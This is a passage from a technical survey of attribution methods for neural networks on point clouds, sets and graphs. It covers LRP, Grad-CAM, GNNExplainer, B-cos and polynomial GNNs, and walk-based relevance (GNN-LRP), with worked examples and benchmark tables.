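Zheng and colleagues then deleted 200 points from each cloud in ModelNet40, a collection of everyday objects. PointNet's accuracy fell to 44.3% when they chose points by score, to 58.1% with the best method based on critical points, and to 87.7% when they chose at random. They recalculated the scores after every few deletions, which helps with redundancy because a point that can replace a deleted one then gets a high score. But the scores depend on the correct label, so they explain what would cause an error, not necessarily why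 the network gave a wrong answer.

*InfoCons* (2025) notes that gradient methods for point clouds also tend to highlight clusters of points at an object's corners, even across networks with very different designs. All of these networks may well rely on corners. But the edge detector's output resembled heatmaps of photographs, which is a reason to check whether the point-cloud maps depend on the network or only on the object's shape.

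### Cells and particles

An explanation of a model that takes sets of cells or particles can score whole elements or the features within each one. Hense and colleagues cite an earlier study by Sadafi and colleagues that applied LRP to a blood cancer model whose bags contained images of single cells. The study used LRP to map the relevance of pixels within each cell, but not to score whole cells. Adding up the relevance of a cell's pixels would give the cell a score, which would help a doctor decide which cells to look at first.

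Rai and Ganguly's probes revealed which patterns a particle-jet model encodes, but probes don't measure how much each particle contributed to a prediction. Any method that does must handle the fact that the number of elements can depend on the measurement. Suppose a detector records one particle as two, each with half the energy, and the model adds up vectors proportional to energy. The pooled vector stays the same, and LRP gives each record half of the original relevance, so a list of the most relevant particles could leave out both halves of the most important one. If a max-pooling model instead receives two identical records, removing either one doesn't change the output, so both score 0 when elements are scored by removing them one at a time.

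## Attributing a graph prediction to nodes and edges

A graph model pools its nodes much as a set model pools its elements, so the same difficulties with pooling arise. But nodes exchange information before pooling, so the vector at one atom of a molecule also depends on atoms several bonds away. An attribution method therefore has to trace evidence back along the edges as well as divide it among the nodes.

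### Heatmaps over atoms

The first methods for graphs came from image classifiers. *Explainability Methods for Graph Convolutional Neural Networks* (Pope, Kolouri and colleagues, 2019) adapted several, including Grad-CAM and excitation backpropagation. The graph version of Grad-CAM averages each channel's gradient over atoms instead of image positions, using the last message-passing layer. This averaging can hide evidence in photographs, but not in these networks, because mean pooling followed by a linear classifier gives a channel the same gradient at every atom. Excitation backpropagation passes a score down through positive weights only, dividing it in the same proportions as LRP's z⁺ rule.

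A companion paper, *Discovering Molecular Functional Groups Using Graph Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018), tested the methods on three collections of molecules. The networks predicted whether a molecule crosses the blood-brain barrier, inhibits an enzyme called β-secretase, or activates the oestrogen receptor. Grad-CAM's maps differed most between the two classes. Removing the atoms it highlighted reduced accuracy more than for any other method except the gradient method, whose maps barely distinguished the classes. But Grad-CAM highlighted many atoms, which is a drawback on large graphs. Contrastive excitation backpropagation highlighted the fewest, though removing them had little effect on accuracy. According to *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2022), a survey, the experiments favoured Grad-CAM for graphs of moderate size.

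Grad-CAM shows which nodes the evidence ended up in, but it may have come from other nodes. In the A–B–C example from the first section, each layer adds a node's value to its neighbours' values, subtracts 3 and applies a ReLU. After two layers, the node values sum to an output of 9.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Grad-CAM on the last layer | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| LRP at the input (0 rule, bias left out of the denominator) | 0.8 | 2.7 | 5.5 |

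Grad-CAM scores B and C equally because both have the value 4 after two layers. LRP continues back to the starting values and assigns C twice as much relevance as B.

### Explaining an infection

*Explainability Techniques for Graph Convolutional Networks* (Baldassarre and Azizpour, 2019) compares LRP with squared gradients and guided backpropagation on a simulated epidemic. Each node is a person who may be sick or immune, and each edge has a feature that marks the contact as virtual or in-person. A sick person infects everyone they meet in person, except those who are immune. The network has to predict each person's state one step later.

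In one case, a healthy person caught the disease from a neighbour. Squared gradients put most weight on the person's own initial state, since being sicker at the start would have raised the prediction. Guided backpropagation highlighted the sick neighbour but gave very little importance to the edge between them. LRP's explanation was closest to how someone would describe the infection. It gave positive relevance to the neighbour's sickness and to the contact being in person, and negative relevance to the person's own initial health.

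Baldassarre and Azizpour also trained a network to predict how well molecules dissolve in water. LRP gave positive relevance to OH groups, which make a molecule more soluble, and negative relevance to non-polar rings, which make it less soluble. They judged both experiments by looking at individual cases, so the results show that LRP can give sensible explanations of graph predictions but not how often it does.

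### The graph as part of the network

The edges in the epidemic could receive relevance because they had a feature. Baldassarre and Azizpour pointed out that edges with no features, or with identical ones, get no score, even if the prediction depends on them. The formula for a common type of graph layer shows why:

H^(l+1) = ReLU( Ã H^(l) W^(l) ).

H^(l) holds the node vectors after l layers, W^(l) holds the learned weights, and Ã is the table of connections. The node features enter only at the first layer, but Ã multiplies the activities in every layer, as weights do. Scores for the input nodes therefore don't show how the network used the edges. In the example above, deleting the edge B–C lowers the output from 9 to 0, while deleting A–B lowers it only to 6. These effects can't be worked out from the node scores of 0.8, 2.7 and 5.5.

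A node can also matter only because it connects others. Suppose the starting values are 4, 0 and 4, which give an output of 10. The middle node gets no relevance at the input because its starting value is 0. Yet removing it lowers the output to 0, since the other two nodes no longer receive anything. Its importance appears one layer up, where it has a value of 5 and a relevance of 7.9 out of 10.

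For this reason, Baldassarre and Azizpour suggested combining the relevance from several layers. *Layerwise Relevance Visualization in Convolutional Text Graph Classifiers* (Schwarzenberg, Hübner and colleagues, 2019) used this idea to explain a model that sorts sentences from medical abstracts into five types, such as "method" and "result". Each word is a node, and the edges are grammatical links between words. Schwarzenberg and colleagues treated Ã as the weights of an extra layer, so each graph layer became two ordinary layers, one that transforms the node vectors and one that mixes them. LRP's z⁺ rule then works on both. An edge's relevance is the amount of relevance that passes along it between one layer and the next.

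In the A–B–C example, again with the 0 rule, edge B–C carries a total relevance of 8.3 over the two layers and A–B carries 1.8. The remaining 7.9 stays at the same node from one layer to the next. The two edges rank in the same order as in the deletion test. Unlike walk relevance, though, these totals don't show whether relevance that crossed one edge went on to cross the other.

The text classifier had a weighted F1 score of 0.822. For one "result" sentence, it relied mainly on the words "total", "patients" and "116", and gathered their information at "116" in two steps. "Patients" contributed more after its vector had been combined with that of "total", which a single map of the input words would not have shown. Deleting the most relevant edges first reduced performance much faster than deleting the least relevant first. However, Schwarzenberg and colleagues had moved the ReLU and removed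 biases to suit the rule, and they tracked only positive evidence.

In *Edge-Level Explanations for Graph Neural Networks by Extending Explainability Methods*, Kasanishi, Wang and Yamasaki (2021) extended other image methods to edges. In *Explaining Dynamic Graph Neural Networks via Relevance Back-propagation*, Xie, Liu and Shen (2022) applied LRP to graphs that change over time, such as road traffic networks. Their method passes relevance back through the recurrent unit that links successive snapshots, treating its gates as constants, and then through the graph layers for each snapshot.

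### Learning a mask over the edges

Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019), in *GNNExplainer*, designed a method specifically for graphs. It looks for a small subgraph S that tells us as much as possible about the prediction Y, as measured by mutual information:

MI(Y, S) = H(Y) − H(Y | S).

H is the entropy, a measure of uncertainty. H(Y) is the same for every subgraph, so the best subgraph is the one that leaves the model least uncertain. There are usually too many subgraphs to try them all, so GNNExplainer replaces the choice of keeping or deleting each edge with a weight between 0 and 1. The trained network stays fixed while the method does the following:

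1. Give each edge e an adjustable number m_e, and convert it to a weight σ(m_e) with the logistic function σ.
2. Run the network on the graph with these edge weights.
3. Compute the loss, −log P(y), where P(y) is the probability of the class to be explained. Add a penalty for the total weight of the edges and another for weights that are not close to 0 or 1.
4. Adjust the numbers by gradient descent to lower the loss, and repeat from step 2.
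5. Keep the edges with the highest weights.

The method can learn a mask over node features at the same time. It replaces masked features with values sampled from the data instead of zeros, because a value near zero may be informative.

Ying and colleagues tested GNNExplainer on artificial graphs with small patterns attached, such as five-node "houses", six-node cycles and grids. The network had to classify nodes by their place in these patterns, so the correct edges were known. GNNExplainer was 17.1% more accurate on average than the gradient and attention methods they compared it with, and up to 43.0% more accurate on the grids. They limited each explanation to the true size of the pattern, which a user would not normally know. On molecules that cause mutations, GNNExplainer highlighted carbon rings and the groups NH₂ and NO₂.

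Ying and colleagues argued that gradients are unsuitable for graphs, because the gradient for an edge may be large only over a very small interval of the edge's value between 0 and 1. They also noted that an edge may matter only if another path completes a cycle with it, so adding up separate edge scores would miss the edges' joint effect. But their method can reduce to gradients in simple cases. *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (2025) proves this for a model whose score is a sum of gradient times input over a node's neighbours. For that model, the subgraph with the highest mutual information contains exactly the edges for which gradient times input is positive.

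Suppose three neighbours contribute 2, 1 and −1 to a node's score. The total is 2, which gives a probability of σ(2) = 0.88. GNNExplainer's objective favours keeping only the first two edges, which raises the probability to 0.95, so the explanation leaves out the evidence against the prediction. Adding the second edge lowers the loss by only 0.08, so a size penalty of more than 0.08 per edge would exclude that edge too.

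### Faster and more stable alternatives

GNNExplainer repeats its optimisation for every prediction. PGExplainer avoids this by training a small network that predicts edge masks for new graphs. According to *Probing GNN Explainers* (2021), PGExplainer explains only the graph's structure, not its node features, and treats the selection of each edge as independent of the others, which is questionable for a ring whose bonds matter only together. SubgraphX searches through whole subgraphs instead of using soft masks, and scores them with approximate Shapley values. CF-GNNExplainer instead looks for the fewest edges whose removal changes the prediction.

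A learned mask can depend on where the optimisation starts. *Graph Neural Network Explanations are Fragile* (2024) notes that the initial mask may be random, and that the final explanation consists of the k edges with the highest values. If several edges have similar values, a small change in any of them can alter the explanation. The mask also makes the network process edges at partial strength, such as 30%, which may never have occurred in training.

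*B-cos GNNs* (Groß, Solanki and Wolf, 2026) measured some of these problems. In its tests, GNNExplainer took about 0.3 seconds per graph, four to five times as long as integrated gradients. On one artificial dataset, GNNExplainer's average overlap with the correct nodes was 0.57, with a standard deviation of 0.14 over five runs. Some of this variation may come from the network, which was retrained for each run.

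### Building the explanation into the model

Groß and colleagues proposed changing the network so that it needs no separate explainer. They used B-cos units, which come from image classification. For an input x and a weight vector w of length 1, such a unit computes

f(x) = |cos(x, w)|^(B−1) · (w·x),

where cos(x, w) is the cosine of the angle between them. With B = 1 the unit is linear. With a larger B, the output is high only if the input points in nearly the same direction as the weights. For example, if x = (3, 4), w = (0.8, 0.6) and B = 2, the dot product is 4.8 and the cosine is 0.96, so the output is 4.6. Each input contributes 2.3.

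The cosine scales the weights, so the unit acts linearly for any given input. Adding up the neighbours' vectors is also linear. Multiplying the scaled weights through all the layers therefore gives one set of weights for the whole network, and each node feature contributes its value times its weight. The network has no biases, so the contributions add up exactly to the output. Computing them takes one forward and one backward pass.

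Groß and colleagues put these units into a GIN and compared it with an ordinary GIN explained by GNNExplainer or integrated gradients, and with GSAT, a model that learns to select a subgraph as part of its training. There were three datasets in which the relevant nodes were known:

- **BA-2Motif:** artificial graphs with a house or a cycle attached.
- **Di-Halo-Benzene:** molecules with two halogen atoms on a ring. The class depends on both the type of halogen and the positions of the two atoms.
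- **MNIST-75sp:** handwritten digits divided into small regions, with each region as a node.

They selected as many top-scoring nodes as there were relevant nodes, then divided the number of nodes in both sets by the number in at least one, so a perfect match scores 1.

| Method | BA-2Motif | Di-Halo-Benzene | MNIST-75sp | Milliseconds per graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-cos GIN | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.6–1.2 |
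| Integrated gradients | 0.54 | 0.83 | 0.63 | 61–78 |
| GSAT | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.4–0.7 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.57 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 291–327 |

The B-cos model was somewhat less accurate than the ordinary GIN on real molecules. Its F1 score was 0.72 on NCI1, a set of compounds tested against lung cancer, compared with 0.80 for the GIN. On MolHIV, which concerns compounds that inhibit HIV, the scores were 0.73 and 0.79. The B-cos model did no worse than the GIN on PATTERN, an artificial node classification task, and did better on the digits. Groß and colleagues used B = 2 as a compromise. Increasing B to 3 improved the explanations further but slightly reduced performance on the real molecules.

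Groß and colleagues describe the explanations as faithful by construction, but contributions that add up to the output can still miss part of an input's effect. Suppose x = (3, 4), w = (1, 0) and B = 2. The output is 1.8, and the method attributes all of it to the first input. If the second input were 0, the cosine would rise from 0.6 to 1 and the output would be 3. The second input therefore lowers the output by 1.2, but its contribution is 0 because the method treats the cosine as a constant, much as LRP can treat attention weights. Groß and colleagues acknowledge that ReLU networks allow a similar calculation. They see the advantage of B-cos networks in the weights, which training pushes to line up with the relevant inputs. The high overlap scores support this, although they compare different models' explanations with a known answer and don't test faithfulness directly.

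### Computing integrated gradients exactly

Feng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A Polynomial Architecture–Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann–Shapley Attribution in GNNs*, also changed a GIN, but to make integrated gradients (also known as Aumann–Shapley attribution) exact. In ordinary networks, the method is approximate because it averages the gradient at a limited number of points along its path. Their network, PolyGIN, makes it exact by replacing ReLU(z) with z + θz², where θ is a learned number, and using a normalisation step that only multiplies by learned constants.

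The class score (before the softmax) is then a polynomial in the node features. Each block at most doubles its degree, so with L blocks the degree is at most 2^L, and the gradient along the path has degree at most 2^L − 1. Gauss–Legendre quadrature integrates a polynomial of that degree exactly with 2^(L−1) points.

With one block, the gradient at a single point is enough. For f(x) = x + x², with an input of 3 and a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 + 2x, which equals 4 at the midpoint of the path. Multiplying this by the distance of 3 gives 12, which equals f(3) − f(0). The gradient at the input is 7, which would give 21 instead.

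Feng and colleagues used four blocks, so they needed eight points. The scores then added up to the change in output, apart from rounding errors. The table shows the average accuracy over ten runs.

| Dataset | GIN | PolyGIN |
|---|---|---|
| BA-Shapes (houses attached to an artificial graph) | 97.3% | 96.4% |
| BBBP (crossing the blood-brain barrier) | 89.9% | 89.9% |
| BACE (inhibiting β-secretase) | 83.6% | 84.3% |
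| Graph-SST2 (sentiment of sentences) | 91.0% | 90.2% |
| Mutagenicity | 81.8% | 81.0% |

The losses were under one percentage point, but PolyGIN trained for longer on three of the five datasets, with 800 passes instead of 100 on Mutagenicity. The approach suits fairly shallow networks because the number of points doubles with each block and repeated squaring can make activities very large.

In removal tests, Feng and colleagues' framework did better than GNNExplainer, PGExplainer, Grad-CAM, FlowX (which scores the routes that messages take) and ordinary integrated gradients. Ordinary integrated gradients used 50 points, which should already be fairly accurate on a smooth function, so a large lead over it would suggest that something other than the exact integral, such as the change of network, was responsible.

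Even exact scores are open to interpretation. They depend on the baseline, which was a graph with all node features set to zero, and Bilodeau and colleagues' impossibility theorem also applies to exact integrated gradients. Neither PolyGIN nor the B-cos model gives scores for edges. In the example with starting values of 4, 0 and 4, both would give the middle node a score of 0, although it is the only link between the other two.

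### Tissue and pollinators

In a graph of tissue, each node can be a cell, which is easier for a doctor to interpret than a pixel. In *Quantifying Explainers of Graph Neural Networks in Computational Pathology*, Jaume, Pati and colleagues (2020) built such graphs from 4,391 images of breast tissue, which averaged 1,468 cell nuclei each. They connected each nucleus to up to five close neighbours and trained a GIN to classify the tissue as benign, atypical or malignant. The GIN's weighted F1 score was 74.2%.

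They then used four methods to find the 5 to 50 most important nuclei in each image, and measured properties of these nuclei such as size, shape and colour texture. If a property differs strongly between the important nuclei of two classes, the model may be using it to tell the classes apart. They also asked three pathologists to rank the properties by how useful they are for distinguishing the classes. The table shows agreement with the pathologists summed over the three pairs of classes, so it can range from −3 to 3.

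| Method | Average difference between classes | Agreement with pathologists |
|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 6.25 | 0.72 |
| Grad-CAM++ (a variant of Grad-CAM) | 5.85 | 1.16 |
| Grad-CAM | 5.80 | 1.14 |
| LRP | 4.44 | −0.87 |
| Random nuclei | 3.00 | −0.86 |

With GNNExplainer, the size of the nuclei separated the classes best, totalling 12.97, compared with 5.82 for colour texture and 2.33 for how densely the nuclei were packed. This makes medical sense, because malignant cells tend to have larger nuclei. For benign and atypical tissue, the pair the model distinguished least well, none of the methods' rankings matched the pathologists' ranking.

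LRP treated the graph as Schwarzenberg and colleagues did, and agreed with the pathologists no better than a random choice of nuclei. This makes it less useful to a pathologist, but not necessarily less faithful to the model, which may have relied on something the pathologists would not use.

Sometimes the features matter more than the nodes. Anakok, Barbillon and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability of Graph Neural Networks to Assess Effects of Global Change Drivers*, studied about 500,000 interactions between plants and pollinating insects, recorded by volunteers across France, to learn how climate and land use affect the network's connectivity, the average probability that a plant and a pollinator interact. They mainly used gradient-based methods, including integrated gradients, because most mask-based methods explain classifications and score nodes or subgraphs instead of features.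 The explanations suggested that land use affects connectivity. Some of the estimated effects changed when the model corrected for differences in how the volunteers had collected the data, so the uncorrected estimates probably reflected in part the volunteers' behavior rather than the insects'.

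## Attributing a graph prediction to walks

Edge scores show how much relevance crosses each connection, but not where it goes next. *Higher-Order Explanations of Graph Neural Networks via Relevant Walks* (Schnake, Eberle and colleagues, 2020) introduced GNN-LRP, which scores whole walks. A walk consists of one node at the input and one in every layer after it. Each node after the first is either the same as the previous node or one of its neighbours.

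### Five walks on a path

Suppose three nodes form a path, a–b–c. In each of two layers, every node adds its neighbours' values to its own, with no ReLU and no bias. Only node a starts with a nonzero value.

| | a | b | c | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| After one layer | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| After two layers | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

The output is the final sum, 5, to which five walks contribute 1 each: aaa, aab, aba, abb and abc. A repeated letter means the signal followed a self-loop, so it stayed at the same node for one layer.

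Attribution to the input nodes assigns the entire output of 5 to node a, because the other nodes start at zero. But removing b reduces the output to 1, because four of the five walks pass through b and only aaa remains. Removing c eliminates only abc, which leaves an output of 4.

### Why the output splits into walks

To derive these scores, Schnake and colleagues treat the edges, rather than the node values, as the input. If λ_ab is the weight of the edge between a and b, and λ_aa is the weight of the self-loop at a, the output of the example is

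f = λ_aa² + λ_aa·λ_ab + λ_ab² + λ_ab·λ_bb + λ_ab·λ_bc.

With every weight equal to 1, this gives 5. Each term is a product of two edge weights because the network has two layers and uses the edges once in each. Multiplying the gradient for each edge by its weight gives 3 for the loop at a, 5 for a–b, 1 for the loop at b and 1 for b–c. These scores add up to 10 instead of 5 because every walk contributes once for each of its steps.

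A network with ReLUs has a similar form if the steps that combine a node's information and compute the output are piecewise linear and positively homogeneous. A step is positively homogeneous if multiplying its input by a positive number s multiplies its output by s. ReLU layers are piecewise linear, but they are positively homogeneous only if they have no biases. Under these conditions, multiplying all the edge weights by s multiplies the output of a T-layer network by s^T. As long as the same ReLUs stay active, the output is a polynomial in which every term is a product of T edge weights.

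Schnake and colleagues then apply a Taylor expansion, using a copy of the graph in which every edge weight has been multiplied by s as the reference point. As s approaches 0, all terms of order below T vanish. Terms above order T are zero because a polynomial of degree T has no higher derivatives. What remains is one score for each collection B of T edges:

R_B = (1/α_B!) · ∂ᵀf/(∂λ₁ … ∂λ_T) · λ₁ ⋯ λ_T.

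The factor α_B! corrects for repeated edges. For the walk that uses the loop at a twice, the second derivative is 2 and α_B! is 2, so the score is 1. The scores add up exactly to the output. The method still has a baseline, which is the same graph with all edge weights, including those of the self-loops, set to zero.

A set of edges has no order, so the same edges can form several walks. For example, the edge a–b and the loop at b allow both abb and bba, although bba contributes 0 here because b starts at 0. Separating the walks shows in which layer the signal moved.

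### Nested relevance propagation

Computing high-order derivatives directly is impractical for a large network. Schnake and colleagues proved that one can get the same scores from a series of ordinary gradients by treating the edges in each layer as separate variables. One multiplies the gradient for an edge in the top layer by its weight, takes the gradient of the result for an edge in the layer below, and so on. They call this version GNN-GI, for gradient times input. GNN-LRP replaces each gradient step with an LRP step. For a graph convolutional network (GCN) the rule is

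R_(jKL…) = Σ_(k in K) [ λ_JK·h_j·ŵ_jk / Σ_J Σ_(j in J) λ_JK·h_j·ŵ_jk ] · R_(kL…),

where ŵ_jk = w_jk + γ·max(0, w_jk). Capital letters stand for nodes in successive layers, small letters for the hidden units within them, and h_j for a unit's activity. This is the usual γ rule, except that the outer sum covers only the units of one node K, not those of all the nodes above.

In the path example, b has a value of 2 in the top layer. Half of it came from a in the layer below and half from b, so each receives 1 and passes it to a at the input. This gives the walks aab and abb. In the middle layer, b receives 1 from each of the three top nodes. Ordinary LRP would merge these into a single 3 before continuing, so it could not distinguish aba, abb and abc. Summing the walk scores by first node recovers the ordinary node scores.

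The choice between gradients and LRP matters when the network has biases. In the previous section's A–B–C example, every node had a bias of −3 and the output was 9. The walk scores add up to 33 with nested gradients, but to 9 with LRP's 0 rule when the bias is left out of the denominator. The LRP scores also show the contribution of walks that cross both edges, which the edge totals could not. These walks account for only 0.9 of the 9, with 0.6 going from C to A and 0.3 from A to C.

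GNN-LRP has no single formula like the one for R_B. Schnake and colleagues justify it with deep Taylor decomposition, which here requires part of the relevance from the layer above to stay roughly constant when the activities in the layer below change. They give rules for several architectures. In a GIN, for example, the method first uses ordinary LRP to pass relevance through the small network inside each node, then divides it among the node's neighbours.

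### Adding and removing nodes

To test the scores, Schnake and colleagues adapted pixel flipping to graphs. They scored a subgraph by adding up all the walks that stay inside it. In the path example, this gives 4 for {a, b} and 1 for {a, c}, which are the outputs the network would actually produce for those subgraphs. Node scores give 5 for both. (With ReLUs, the sums are only estimates, because removing a node can switch other units on or off.)

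Two tasks tested the explanations. The activation task started with an empty graph and repeatedly added the node that gave the highest subgraph score, so a good explanation should raise the model's output quickly. The pruning task removed the nodes that the explanation rated least important, so a good explanation should change the output as little as possible.

The experiments used four kinds of model. The first classified artificial 20-node graphs by how they were grown. The second judged the sentiment of sentences, using a graph of the grammatical links between words. The third, SchNet, predicted the energy or dipole moment of molecules. The fourth was the image classifier VGG-16, which can be treated as a graph network whose nodes are positions on a grid. The table shows the activation scores, where higher is better.

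| Model | GNN-LRP | GNN-GI | LRP on nodes | GNNExplainer | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial graphs, GCN | 2.72 | 1.86 | 2.29 | 2.65 | 0.75 |
| Artificial graphs, GIN | 3.92 | 3.23 | 3.60 | 3.81 | 1.39 |
| Artificial graphs, spectral network | 2.29 | 0.87 | 1.39 | 1.30 | 0.04 |
| Sentiment, GCN | 20.05 | 19.95 | 19.58 | 20.23 | 15.27 |
| SchNet, energy | 10.47 | 10.47 | 10.39 | 10.41 | 8.00 |
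| SchNet, dipole moment | 1.09 | 1.09 | 0.87 | 1.01 | 0.38 |
| VGG-16 | 14.04 | 12.03 | 13.18 | – | 7.90 |

GNN-LRP did best on every model except the sentiment classifier, where it scored 20.05 and GNNExplainer, which learns a mask over the edges, scored 20.23. In the pruning task GNN-LRP had the best score on every model, but again the margin was sometimes tiny. On SchNet's energy predictions, for example, the average change in output was 5.39 for GNN-LRP, 5.43 for GNNExplainer and 5.44 for node scores. The averages come without error ranges, so differences this small are weak evidence that one method is better. The comparison also put GNNExplainer at a disadvantage by adding up its edge weights as if they were shares of the output, which they are not.

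On SchNet, GNN-LRP and GNN-GI are the same method. SchNet's layers lack the structure that the γ rule needs, so Schnake and colleagues had to use the 0 rule, which is equivalent to gradient times input. The SchNet results are therefore evidence for scoring walks, but not for LRP's more robust rules. On VGG-16, however, LRP on nodes did better than GNN-GI on walks, so the choice of rule can matter as much as the choice between nodes and walks.

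### Words, bonds and a dumbbell

In one sentence from the sentiment data, the walks covering "the best movies" had positive scores and those covering "boring pictures" had negative ones. A simpler model that scored each word separately treated "like" as positive even though it followed "didn't". The walks also helped explain mistakes. The graph model classified a sarcastic sentence as positive because its relevant walks covered only short phrases such as "more entertained" and did not connect the words that made the sentence sarcastic. In another sentence, it treated the name Hugh Grant as positive evidence and Sandra Bullock as negative.

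Finding such biases one sentence at a time is slow, so Schnake and colleagues also averaged the score of each word combination over the whole dataset. The most positive single words included "solidly" and "wonderfully", but also "lewis", which should be neutral.

For SchNet's energy predictions, they averaged the relevance of walks along each type of chemical bond over 1,000 molecules. Double bonds contributed more than single bonds, and triple bonds more still, as expected from the energy needed to break them. SchNet receives only atom types and the distances between atoms, so it must have learned the difference from those. In paracetamol, the molecule they examined closely, nearly all the relevance was in walks that stayed at one atom or crossed a single edge. This may explain why walks had so little advantage over node scores in the energy test. Longer walks mattered more for the dipole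 moment, where the advantage was larger.

VGG-16 is known to recognise dumbbells partly by the arm holding them. An ordinary heatmap can highlight both, but can't show whether the network combines them. In a photograph that Schnake and colleagues examined, the walks in the network's third and fourth blocks stayed within the arm or the dumbbell, and those in the fifth converged on a point near the wrist. This suggests the network had joined the two into one concept, though they tested only one such photograph.

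### Scoring a subgraph without listing its walks

The original method needs a forward and a backward pass for each walk, and the number of walks grows exponentially with depth. The three-node path has 17 possible walks in a two-layer network and 19,601 in a ten-layer one. Abandoning a walk as soon as its relevance becomes negligible can save time, but the number of possible walks still grows just as fast.

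A subgraph can be scored without computing each walk separately. *Efficient Higher-order Subgraph Attribution via Message Passing* (Xiong, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) uses the same principle that turns pr + ps + qr + qs into (p + q)(r + s). The method passes relevance backwards as usual but drops whatever leaves the subgraph at each layer. In the path example, the calculation for {a, b} starts with their top values of 2 and 2 and ignores c. In the middle layer, a and b again hold 2 each, and both pass everything to a at the input. The total is 4, the same as the sum of the four walks inside the subgraph.

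For a subgraph S with |S| nodes in a network with L layers, the computation time falls from order |S|^L to order L·|S|². With five nodes and seven layers, it fell from 142 seconds to about 10 milliseconds.

Xiong and colleagues also proposed counting walks that are only partly inside the subgraph. Each visit to a node outside the subgraph multiplies the walk's score by a number α between 0 and 1, and walks that never enter the subgraph don't count. In the path example, node b alone scores 0 if α = 0, because the only walk that never leaves b starts from a value of zero. If α = 0.5, it scores 0.25 for each of aab, aba and abc, and 0.5 for abb, a total of 1.25. If α = 1, it scores 4, the amount the output loses when b is removed. So α = 0 is suited to measuring what a subgraph contributes by itself, and α = 1 to measuring how much the output loses without it.

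In their tests on artificial graphs with a known pattern, α values near 0 worked best. On molecules and sentences, the best value varied with the task and the class. With α tuned for each method, their method beat GNNExplainer, gradients and Grad-CAM in six of eight comparisons. But they left how to choose α to future work, and someone explaining a new prediction may not know the best value.

### Finding the most relevant walks

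A user may want to see only the most important individual walks. Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2023), in *Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks*, found these with the max-product algorithm, a standard way to find the most probable sequence of states in a probabilistic model. If a walk passes through one particular hidden unit at each node, its relevance is a starting value multiplied by one share for each layer. To find the most relevant such walk, the algorithm only has to keep the best path to each unit.

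Shares can be negative, and the product of two negative shares is positive, so the algorithm first looks for the walks with the largest absolute relevance and then keeps the positive ones. To find the second-ranked walk, it groups the remaining walks by the layer at which they first differ from the top-ranked walk, and searches each group.

People want walks between nodes, which are harder to search for because the relevance of each is a sum over many walks between units. Suppose one node walk consists of a single unit walk with relevance 3, and another consists of four unit walks with relevance 1 each. The second has the higher total, 4, but a search for the best unit walk would pick the first. Xiong and colleagues therefore developed AMP-ave, an approximate search for node walks that assumes the units in a node divide their relevance among the units below in similar ways.

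They compared the fast search, AMP-ave, with an exhaustive search on small graphs. AMP-ave was generally accurate when γ was at least 0.2 but inaccurate under the 0 rule. They considered this a minor problem because people rarely use the 0 rule for graph models. But SchNet requires it, so AMP-ave may be unreliable for some of the molecular models that people most want to explain.

The largest test was a simulated epidemic among 1,000 people. In each of four steps, every infected person had a 0.6 probability of infecting each of their contacts. A four-layer GCN predicted who would be infected at the end with 82.5% accuracy, close to the 83.1% possible with full knowledge of the simulation's rules. The top five walks for each prediction recovered 94% of the true chains of infection. Chains assembled from the edges with the highest integrated gradients did clearly worse.

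Finding the top walk took 0.14 seconds and finding the top 25 took 1.2 seconds. GNNExplainer took 61 seconds, and an exhaustive search would have taken more than 3,000 years. The recall is impressive, but the task may sometimes be easier than it sounds. In the example Xiong and colleagues illustrated, only three chains could have infected the person, and those were the top three walks.

### Learned force fields

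Chemists use force fields to simulate how molecules move. A force field computes the energy of an arrangement of atoms, and from this the force on each atom. Many recent force fields are graph networks trained on quantum-mechanical calculations. Their errors on test data are very small, but some still produce simulations in which the molecule falls apart.

Esders, Schnake and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Atomic Interactions in Molecules as Learned by Neural Networks*, used walks to look for the reason. They divided each walk's absolute relevance by the total for all walks, and defined the strength of the interaction between two atoms as the combined share of all walks that visit both. They measured a model's range as the longest distance spanned by any walk with at least a thousandth of the top walk's relevance.

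Some of the findings agreed with chemistry. A molecule's total energy is roughly the sum of contributions from its parts, whereas the energy of its highest occupied electron orbital depends on the whole molecule. SchNet's range was 4.1 ångströms for total energy and 7.0 for orbital energy, and a newer model, PaiNN, had almost the same ranges. But among bonded atoms, pairs of nitrogen atoms had the strongest interactions in SchNet's energy model and the weakest in PaiNN's.

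Physical forces between distant atoms usually weaken as a power of the distance, but in the models with more than one layer and an ordinary cutoff, the interactions weakened exponentially. Esders and colleagues traced this to the design of the networks, in which atoms exchange messages only within a cutoff distance, so the number of walks between two atoms falls roughly exponentially with the distance between them. The comparison with physical laws is indirect, because the interactions in the models were measured as shares of relevance rather than as forces.

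They then trained five versions of PaiNN on a 42-atom peptide and ran 30 simulations with each. The spread in the table is the typical ratio, in powers of ten, of strong to weak interactions between atoms the same distance apart.

| Layers | Cutoff (Å) | Force error (kcal/mol/Å) | Spread | Failed simulations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 0.25 | 0.70 | 22 |
| 2 | 7.5 | 0.25 | 0.54 | 0 |
| 3 | 5 | 0.14 | 0.80 | 0 |
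| 4 | 3.75 | 0.27 | 1.00 | 4 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.33 | 1.70 | 11 |

The one-layer and two-layer networks had the same force error, but the one-layer network failed 22 times and the two-layer network not at all. The walks showed that interactions in the one-layer network, unlike those in the two-layer network, stopped weakening after about 5 ångströms, which makes no chemical sense. In the five-layer network, the problem seemed to be the spread in interaction strength, which exceeded a factor of 10,000 at some distances. But this network also had the largest errors, which were already a reason to distrust it.

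A second comparison is more convincing. Esders and colleagues trained two three-layer networks in which every atom could exchange messages with every other. In one, a smooth function reduced the messages to zero at 15 ångströms. The force errors were almost identical, at 0.163 with this function and 0.159 without it, but 29 of 30 simulations were stable with the function and only 6 without. The walks in the unstable network showed interactions growing stronger again at long distances. Seven networks trained on one molecule are too few to show how reliably such signs predict failure, but the simulations provide a test that doesn't depend on the explanation.

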